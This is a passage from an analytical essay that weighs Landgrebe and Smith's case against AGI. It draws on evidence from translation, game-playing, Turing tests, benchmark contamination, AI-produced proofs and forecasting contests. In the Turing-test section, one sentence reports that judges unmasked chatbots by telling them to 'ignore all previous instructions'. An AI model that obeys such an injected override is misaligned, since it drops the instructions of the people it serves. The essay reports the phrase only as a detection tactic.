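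It bears on AGI in general only if emulation is the only route, as their premise A2 asserts. In a 2012 forum in *Nature* for the centenary of Turing's birth, Brooks, Hassabis and two other scientists discussed whether intelligent machines should be modelled on the brain. The biologist Dennis Bray's view was closest to Landgrebe and Smith's. He thought attempts to build a brain were naive, because a single connection between neurons contains hundreds of different proteins and programmers represent it with one line of code. He thought that reproducing a human brain would take other materials, perhaps something like living cells. But he recommended ordinary circuits for making machines ever more intelligent.

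Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind two years earlier, wanted AI researchers to borrow the brain's algorithms, such as the way it represents places, without copying its cells. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua expected machines to work differently from brains because their hardware has different strengths. Signals travel much more slowly in a brain than in a computer, and a brain learns from far fewer examples, but a computer can store and search much more data.

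AlphaFold 2 supports Shashua's general point because it predicts a protein's folded shape without following the process by which the protein folds. Intelligence is a harder case because there is no databank of correct answers to check it against. But a system that held a good conversation or made a scientific discovery would be evidence against A2, even if nothing inside it resembled a neuron.

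## The record in games, speech, translation and conversation

By the 1960s programmers were writing rules for playing chess, translating and holding conversations. Other engineers later trained systems to do the same jobs. The competition between the two methods is the longest practical test of the first reading, that a phenomenon must be explicitly modelled before a system can reproduce it.

### Speech

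In the early 1970s most speech researchers tried to write down what phoneticians and grammarians knew. A group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek instead treated recognition as a calculation of probabilities. Given a recording, their program searched for the words w with the highest value of P(w) × P(sound | w). The first factor is how likely people are to say those words, which the group estimated by counting short word sequences in text. The second is how likely those words are to produce that sound, estimated from recordings. If a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" twice as well as "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" a thousand times as often, the program scores "recognise speech" 500 times higher.

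Around 2010 researchers began to use neural networks for the second factor. In 2011 a Microsoft team used one to cut the share of wrong words in transcripts of telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. By 2016 Microsoft's error rate was about 5.9 per cent, level with that of professional transcribers working on the same recordings, though IBM soon found that more careful transcribers had a rate of 5.1 per cent.

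### Translation from paired sentences

Jelinek's colleagues Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and others applied the same formula to translation. For the second factor, they needed the probability of each English word being translated as each French word. They estimated these probabilities from about 1.8 million sentence pairs in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, without a dictionary or a grammar.

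Two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur", are enough to show how this works. At the start, each English word has a probability of 1/3 of becoming each of the three French words.

The program first divides each French word among the English words in the same pair, in proportion to the current probabilities. "The" and "house" each get half of "la" and half of "maison", and "the" and "flower" each get half of "la" and half of "fleur". The program then adds up each English word's shares. "The" has a whole "la" (half from each pair), half a "maison" and half a "fleur", so its probability of becoming "la" rises to 1/2 and the other two fall to 1/4 each. "House" has half a "la" and half a "maison", so its probability of becoming either one is 1/2.

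In the second round "maison" no longer divides equally. Its probability is 1/4 under "the" and 1/2 under "house", so "house" gets two-thirds of it. Repeating the two steps gives:

| Rounds | "the" becomes "la" | "house" becomes "maison" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The method works because "the" and "la" occur together in both pairs, which leaves "house" as the best explanation of "maison". The designers didn't tell the program that "la" is an article, but they did write an equation in which every French word comes from a single English word. That is false of real translation, and later versions added probabilities for word order and for one word becoming several. IBM's system was therefore a crude explicit model whose probabilities were estimated from data.

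In 1988 a reviewer of an early IBM paper on statistical translation objected that "the crude force of computers is not science". In a US government evaluation in 1993, IBM's translations read more fluently than those of Systran, the best-known rule-based program, but conveyed less of the original meaning. Google replaced Systran with a statistical system in the 2000s and began replacing that system with a neural network in 2016. In comparisons by human judges, the neural network made about 60 per cent fewer errors than the statistical system.

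A neural translator does not use IBM's word-by-word equation. It produces the translation one word at a time, computing a probability for each possible next word from the whole source text and the words already produced. Training adjusts all the parameters together to make the human translation more probable.

### Low scores and missing meaning

In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith judged this method by the original Transformer's BLEU scores, which were 28.4 out of 100 for English to German and 41.8 for English to French. They called these scores low, said an average bilingual speaker would score 75 to 85, and blamed a method that "lacks semantic dimensions".

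BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with one or more human translations of the same text. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced it in 2002 and reported that a human translator scored about 35 when compared with four other people's translations, and about 26 when compared with two. Scores on different texts are not strictly comparable, but a translator who understands every word can evidently score far below 75. The Transformer's scores are therefore no evidence that meaning was missing.

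Landgrebe and Smith's examples were better evidence than the scores. In January 2019 Google Translate mistranslated a German sentence about ordering someone named Mehl to run. It translated the name as "flour", its literal meaning, so the order was addressed to flour. Landgrebe and Smith also pointed out that such systems lost the connections between sentences. This was true of programs that translated one sentence at a time, but later systems could take in whole documents.

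In 2025, WMT, the main annual comparison of translation systems, covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, using documents of several paragraphs. People judged the translations for half of the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, finished in the top group for most of those pairs. The human judgements matter because, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, automatic scores may favour systems that use similar scores to choose among their own candidate translations.

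### Games

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It judged positions with a formula whose terms people had chosen. Nobody managed to write an equally good formula for Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started with only the rules.

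AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the rules to explore about 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. This search usually finds better moves than the network alone would. After each game the program plays against itself, the optimiser adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search results and its estimates come closer to the actual winner. The next search starts from this improved network.

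After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its games against leading professionals. In 2018 AlphaZero, which used the same method, played 1,000 games of chess against the program Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. Stockfish's developers, who had refined its hand-written formula for years, added a neural network in 2020 and removed the formula in 2024.

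AlphaGo Zero still had an explicit model of the game, because it was given the rules of Go, which determine exactly which position follows each move. DeepMind removed this model too in MuZero, published in *Nature* in 2020. MuZero has one network that turns what is on the board or screen into a list of numbers, a second that predicts how those numbers will change after a given move, and a third that estimates good moves and the likely result. It plans by applying the second network repeatedly. Training requires the numbers only to yield correct predictions of rewards, good moves and results, not to reproduce the board.

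MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and the Japanese game shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about twenty times as far above random play as a human tester's. The programmers supplied the moves allowed in the current position and the results, but no game rules for MuZero to use in its search. MuZero therefore counts against the first reading, while its second network is a model inside the finished program, as the second reading requires.

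*There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, by Landgrebe and Smith, attributes the success at Go to automatic scoring. It describes the Go program as collecting points for captured stones and territory during play. AlphaGo Zero received only one signal per game, for winning or losing, and had to learn which moves had helped. This mistake does not undermine their general point, since a game still has a winner. They conclude that reinforcement learning (training by rewards) could not produce a good conversationalist, because they hold that a machine cannot score a conversation.

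Conversation has no score as a game does, so engineers asked people which of two replies they preferred, trained a second network to predict these preferences, and used its predictions as the reward when training the language model. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. People have to judge replies for this method to work, but nobody has to write down what makes a reply good.

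### Prediction and understanding

Statisticians had argued about the same choice in 2001, when Leo Breiman published *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Statisticians in one culture assume a particular equation for how nature turns inputs into outputs and fit its coefficients. Those in the other treat the mechanism as unknown, look for any function that predicts the outputs, and test it on data not used in the fitting. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture and thought this had led them to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions. In one of his examples, predicting which hepatitis patients would survive, a standard equation was wrong in 17.4 per cent of cases, while his own method, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong in 12.3 per cent.

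In a published comment, the statistician David Cox replied that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in which the data were collected, such as how many cancers a country would avoid if its doctors used fewer X-rays. Breiman's test does not cover such cases, because his test data came from the same source as the rest. Landgrebe and Smith raise much the same concern about distribution shift.

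The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 2011 that researchers who model language statistically had adopted a strange idea of success, which was to approximate unanalysed data. He later imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that learned from endless videos of what happens outside the window. He argued that the computer might predict the next scene better than any physicist, but that this would not be physics.

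Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agreed that engineering success is not the measure of science, but he thought it was evidence that a model has got something right. He also argued that language is messier than rules suggest. For example, a well-known English spelling rule is "i before e except after c", but Norvig found "cie", as in "science", more often than "cei" in a huge collection of text.

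One of Chomsky's claims had by then failed a test. In 1957 he wrote that any statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English, since nobody had said either. In 2000 Fernando Pereira used newspaper text to train a simple statistical model that sorted words into classes. The model assigned the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed one.

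Chomsky is right that a system can predict well without explaining anything. AlphaGo Zero's parameters, for example, are not a theory of Go that a person could learn from. But the modelling premise is about what engineers need to reproduce a phenomenon. Chomsky's video-watching computer succeeds without a theory, so it would be a counterexample to the first reading of that premise.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a stronger conclusion from the history of research on chess, Go, speech and vision. He argued that building in human knowledge helps at first but eventually holds back progress, and that general methods of search and learning do better in the end because computation keeps getting cheaper. He wanted researchers to build in only methods of discovery, rather than existing human knowledge.

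The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered that people still supply the ingenuity, now by designing the networks and assembling the data. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling added that AlphaGo had a perfect simulator and so an unlimited supply of examples. He expected explicit models to remain useful where data are scarce or conditions change. The evidence from weather and proteins partly supports these critics, because AlphaFold 2 has geometry built in and FourCastNet failed on storms stronger than any in its training data. However, neither critic argues that a phenomenon must be mathematically modelled before a computer can reproduce it.

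### The 2019 forecast about dialogue

Landgrebe and Smith made their boldest claims about conversation, before chatbots could converse well. In their 2019 paper on AGI, they named three "insurmountable hurdles": dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model, nobody could ever collect enough data, and the words alone do not reveal what speakers leave implicit.

For the first hurdle, they went through the types of model one by one. Differential equations cannot handle so many variables. The usual models of share prices assume that each change is independent of the past, which is untrue of remarks in a conversation. Hidden Markov models, which IBM used for speech, assume that the next step depends only on the present state. But Jack may answer Mary's seventh remark by returning to her third and drawing on a memory unknown to her.

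A language model takes in the conversation so far, up to some maximum length, so Mary's third remark is still part of the input when the model computes a reply to her seventh. Jack's private memory makes it hard to predict what he will say, but a convincing conversation only requires the program to say something that a person in his place might have said.

As evidence for the second hurdle, they reported that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered only 4.1 per cent of questions correctly in one test. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with over a hundred times as many parameters and much more training text. It answered 14.6 per cent of the same kind of question correctly, and 29.9 per cent after being shown some examples. Landgrebe and Smith had written that machines would not learn to speak as people do even with orders of magnitude more data than Google Translate used. They also predicted that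 most people would "rapidly sense" that something was wrong with their machine partner.

### Turing tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested almost exactly this prediction in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first circulated in 2025. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The programs included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

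Some of the language models received only background information about the game and brief instructions to convince the judge. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The experimenters then ran a second experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per game. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the program for the person. Guessing would produce 50 per cent.

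| Program | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four. In an earlier test by the same researchers, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games at best, compared with 66 per cent for people, according to *Who are you?* (2026).

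The persona made a large difference. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. The experimenters' persona was a description of a character in ordinary English, and nobody could derive a single reply from it. A defender of the modelling premise might still call it the missing model, but it was not a mathematical one.

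Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, later removed even that help. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game as the human players and had it write its own role instructions, adding only that its answers should be about as long as the person's. They ran the test in Finnish, which has much less training text than English and differs a good deal between writing and everyday speech. They predicted that judges would beat chance. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but most judges clearly did not spot it quickly.

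The judges' questions also bear on Landgrebe and Smith's view that a program would give itself away because it has no body, biography or experience of life. In Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on style, because they took colloquial Finnish for a sign of a person. They did somewhat better when they asked about memories and feelings. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. So what people leave unsaid is sometimes missing from the data, but much less often than the third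 hurdle implies.

Machines do not always pass as human in conversation. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another. People mistook some models for humans, but the experimenters concluded that human traits were still recognisable, though with some ambiguity.

### What "narrow" and "understands nothing" protect

Rapaport (2026) observes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people think language models have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, others think they have passed without being intelligent, and others think they have not passed. Fifteen minutes of typed chat does not meet Landgrebe and Smith's standard. In 2019 they rejected Turing's version of the test as a criterion for AGI and asked instead for spoken dialogue of any length, with a machine that sees its partner, sometimes takes the initiative,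 and never forces the partner to make allowances.

In 2024 they replied to the arrival of ChatGPT. They wrote that a language model is narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts about what its training material contains, however vast that material is. In their view, it understands neither the prompts nor its own answers and merely computes the most likely sequence of symbols. They also repeated the argument that nobody could collect the data needed to train a model for conversation, because after a few exchanges a conversation could have taken more courses than there are stars in the galaxy.

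The vast number of courses a conversation can take is not enough to show that a computer cannot converse. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after seeing a tiny fraction of them. This was possible because good moves in different positions have something in common, as good replies in different conversations also appear to.

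The reply about understanding concerns what goes on in the machine. In their paper on making AI meaningful, Landgrebe and Smith define meaning as the relevance that people give to what they perceive for their own thoughts and actions. By that definition, a program with no concerns of its own understands nothing, however well it translates or talks, and no score could show otherwise. But in 2019 they used the absence of meaning to explain why translations were poor and to predict that conversations would be unconvincing. If a system that understands nothing can translate a document well and pass for a person, these tasks do not require understanding in their sense, so they can keep the definition but can no longer use it to predict performance.

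One can defend the conclusion that AGI does not yet exist by calling language models narrow. At least for typed conversation, this does not defend the claims that no type of model applies to open conversation, that there could never be enough data for it, or that most people would quickly notice the machine. "Narrow" used to mean confined to one task, such as Go or spam filtering. Landgrebe and Smith now apply it to programs that translate, write software and chat about almost anything, because they hold that these programs cannot go beyond their training material. Researchers can test this factual claim with problems that were not in the material.

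## Tests on material that cannot have been in the training data

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith gave a reason to distrust the high test scores of language models. Developers train these models on a large part of the web, which contains many of the test problems and their answers, so a high score may reflect only overlap between the test and the training data. Researchers call this overlap benchmark contamination, where a benchmark is a standard set of test problems.

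Landgrebe and Smith mention an experiment in which researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked models to supply it. Some commercial models could. Knowing the subject would help a model find the right answer, but not the wording of a particular wrong one, so the questions were probably in these models' training data. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect such contamination.

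### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real problem reports in open-source software. The model receives the report and the code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

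OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

Landgrebe and Smith cite these flaws as a reason to doubt high scores, but a test that rejects correct answers makes scores too low. The flaws support their case only if models also remember the original fixes, and so know which names the tests require. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without knowing the original fixes, a perfect programmer who lacked that knowledge would score about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

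OpenAI also found direct evidence of memorisation. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change and the lines it affected.

Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right about this benchmark. They contrast it with SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models scored about 23 per cent at its release, though they acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also harder. SWE-bench Pro includes 276 tasks from private code that Scale Labs obtained through partnerships with 18 startups. By June 2026, according to Wombatech, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 47.1 per cent of these private tasks. That score is well below those on SWE-bench Verified, but memory of published fixes can hardly explain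 it.

### What Landgrebe and Smith predict

Landgrebe and Smith concede that the audits "do not by themselves supply an empirical case" against AGI. A bad test does not show what the model can do. But they predict that machines will fail good tests, in which the material is held out of training, continually renewed and hard to optimise for, because machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or a piece of one).

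Taken literally, this prediction was false long before 2026. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, far more than any training text contains, so most long questions people type into a chatbot are new sequences. The prediction is more interesting if it means that models fail when a problem requires an idea or fact that the training material does not supply.

### The dispute about puzzles

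Landgrebe and Smith say that one experiment has already made this failure obvious. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that they could make steadily harder to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

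The models could solve small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that the AI model Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the experiment. In one puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, no solution exists, yet the experimenters counted these cases as failures. Some solutions to another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, were too long for the models to write out. At ten tokens a move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000.

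The length limit does not explain every failure, since most models failed with fewer than nine disks, and a list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit. He also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials nearly all the programs were correct.

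Neither result is much evidence of how models handle new material. For decades, textbooks have printed the Tower of Hanoi and the program that solves it, so the models did not fail for lack of examples, and they may have written the program from memory. The large puzzles mainly test whether a model can carry out a very long procedure without a mistake. If each move has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting the whole solution right is 77 per cent with eight disks, 36 per cent with ten and under 2 per cent with twelve. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar account of compounding errors to explain why some puzzles are harder to learn than others.

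The river puzzle is better evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce the 31 moves for five disks but not the 11 moves that take three pairs across the river. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few worked examples of the larger river puzzles. If they are right, this model depended heavily on familiar cases.

Later results on these puzzles are mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from 2025, again including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on nine puzzles and still found a sharp collapse in performance. Other studies separate finding a strategy from carrying it out. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy in the prompt and compares one long answer with a separate request for each move, in which the model sees only the current position. In late 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues also requested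 each move separately and chose it by a vote among repeated answers. Their system completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Engineers can therefore reduce failures on long procedures, and such procedures are not a good test of whether models can go beyond their training material.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An open mathematical problem is a better test, because nobody can have published the answer. On 6 October 2026, three days before the date on Landgrebe and Smith's paper, OpenAI released its model's results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved. The typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Forty-two per cent also had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which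 a computer can check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Suppose every guest at a party must wear one of ten colours. Each rule concerns two guests, and the colour the first one wears determines the colour the second must wear. If all the rules can be satisfied together, the host can easily find a way to do it by trying each colour for one guest and following the rules from there. But if the best possible arrangement breaks 1 per cent of the rules, the conjecture implies that, with enough colours, even finding an arrangement that satisfies 1 per cent of them is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for finding one would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that researchers believe have none.

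Proofs in this area usually use a code to turn each guest's colour into a long, repetitive string, so that a few spot checks reveal whether the strings are consistent. Much therefore depends on the choice of code. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years, and her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper horribly written, but said that it introduces a "completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the two codes she would have expected. Lean had checked the proof, but Aaronson added that apparently no human had yet understood it.

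One of the results that followed on 24 November concerns the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. An ant walking along the edges of a cube, which has six faces and three dimensions, can get from any corner to any other in at most three edges. Warren Hirsch asked in the 1950s whether the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough, as it is for the cube. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010, but it needed only slightly more edges. That left open the polynomial version, that some polynomial in the two numbers, such as their product, is always enough.

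OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial is enough. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that this matters for optimisation because the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under many constraints, moves from corner to corner of such a shape. She also writes that experts had disagreed about the answer, and that most would not have bet either way. The model therefore had no consensus to repeat. The practical effect is small, since the smallest shape in the proof has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions.

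Kalai led an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and another on a different problem in 2015, as he recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). The November release settled both problems. Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that in the same month Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

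Some of these proofs rely heavily on known methods. OpenAI's October paper on the Riemann zeta function, for instance, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human mathematicians often work this way too, and combining two methods for the first time still produces something that was not in the training material. The proofs therefore refute the prediction in its general form.

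### Whether mathematics is a special case

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics, like Go, has fixed rules. A proof checker accepts or rejects every attempt, so developers can train a model on as many scored attempts as their resources allow. Mathematical truths also do not change between training and use, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's prediction was about data from a changing, non-ergodic world.

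This is a fair reply, but anyone who sets the proofs aside because they follow fixed rules must also set aside the Tower of Hanoi experiment that Landgrebe and Smith cite. The rules of logic also determine only which steps are allowed, and the model still had to invent the code. Still, testing a model on theorems cannot rule out that it is excellent at proofs but helpless when a government falls or a company changes its plans.

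### Questions about the future

Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds a contest in which AI programs, or bots, compete with people on questions whose answers do not exist yet. The spring 2026 questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before 15 March. According to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions and compared their combined forecast with the professionals' combined forecast.

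Nobody gave the bots a model of car sales. Metaculus's own bots receive a summary of recent news and a page of general advice. The instructions are to consider the time left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about, then to give a probability.

For a yes-or-no question, the score depends on the probability each side gave to what happened. If the professionals gave it 70 per cent and the bots gave it 60, the bots score 100 × ln(60/70), or about −15. A score of 0 means the two sides did equally well.

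| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest season. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 per cent of the time. That does not prove they are equal, because scores vary widely from question to question. Among individual forecasters, people still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

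In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, points to another Metaculus contest, open to people and bots, in which a bot was leading in August and bots held five of the top ten places. He now works with a company that builds such bots.

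ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, provides weaker evidence for a similar conclusion. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

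Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It adds that a bot can copy the market. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. These are good reasons to prefer the Metaculus contest, which uses new human forecasts every season. Good Judgment itself cites that contest because the professionals had been winning by a large margin, but that margin had almost disappeared by summer 2026.

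The objection about fixed rules does not apply to forecasting. Landgrebe and Smith thought that machines could not learn to predict oil prices because the prices depend on political and economic events, as do many of the Metaculus questions. The contest measures a skill. If the professionals and the best bots had drawn because both were guessing, all forecasters would do about equally well, but in summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, and a year earlier even the ten best bots were 20 points behind. The best bots now have about as much of this skill as the professionals. Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI only requires a machine to cope about as well as people do.

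### What forecasting leaves out

Forecasting questions are nevertheless unusually well defined. Someone else has decided that the question matters, worded it precisely, set a deadline within a few months and written down how to settle it. The bot only has to return probabilities, without having to notice the problem, persuade anyone or deal with the consequences of its answer. A good forecaster might still be unable to calm an angry customer, run a team for a year or cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

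Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could ever supply training data for such practical intelligence is doubtful, though the proofs and forecasts do not test it. Michael Polanyi's cyclist cannot state the rule that keeps the bicycle upright, yet sensors can record the speed, lean and handlebar angle, and a robot can collect more data by riding and falling off. Social skills are harder to record, since much of what matters between two people may have happened years before recording began.

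## Whether trained systems contain models of their targets

A bot that forecasts political events about as well as professionals may contain something like a model of politics, or only many rules of thumb. We cannot tell which from its scores. The answer matters to the second reading of the modelling premise, that the finished program must contain a model of its target, at least if "model" means an internal model that the program uses.

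Mathematicians have tried to prove that successful systems must have internal models. Experimenters have trained networks on targets they understood completely, such as board games and planetary orbits, and then examined the networks' internals for models of those targets.

### The good regulator theorem

The most famous attempt at a proof is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. A regulator keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is 0 if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied.

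Suppose the weather is equally likely to be mild, cool or freezing. A regulator keeps the room comfortable in mild and cool weather. In freezing weather it picks at random between a heater setting that keeps the room comfortable and one that leaves it cold. The room is then comfortable five times out of six, and the entropy of its state (comfortable or cold) is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always used the better setting in freezing weather, the entropy would be 0.

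The proof generalises this. A regulator that picks at random between actions with different outcomes could always lower the entropy by taking only the action whose outcome is already more common. If the actions have the same outcome, picking at random is harmless but needlessly complicated. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always takes the same action in a given state of the system.

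Conant and Ashby call a good regulator a model of its system because its actions correspond to the system's states, and they concluded that making a model is compulsory rather than optional. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, replies in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that this may be "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so a device that only copies its input would count as a model. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a device that does the same thing in every state can also count. Even a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F is a good regulator under the theorem, which judges regulators by the entropy of the outcome, a measure only of how much the outcome varies.

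Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator must keep a model. Imagine a navigator who reads the instruments in the morning and may write one note. In the afternoon the captain will ask for one of many possible decisions, such as whether to turn, slow down or drop anchor, and the navigator will have only the note to go on. If the decision must be the best possible, the note must preserve everything in the readings that could matter to any of the decisions. If the note must also be as short as possible, it can contain nothing else. Wentworth proves that, when the possible decisions are varied enough, the note must amount to the probabilities of the ship's possible positions, given the readings. So a system needs a model when it must store information compactly for a task it cannot foresee.

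Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend the original slogan in a different way in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently, but they admit that these beliefs may be trivial. For example, because a doorstop holds a door open, an observer can credit it with the permanent belief that the door is in one of the positions in which it stays open. The interpretation is more informative for a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

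Even if the slogan were true, it would not support the first reading, that people need an explicit model before they build a system. Conant and Ashby wrote that the model might have "simply developed as the regulator was improved".

### The internal model principle

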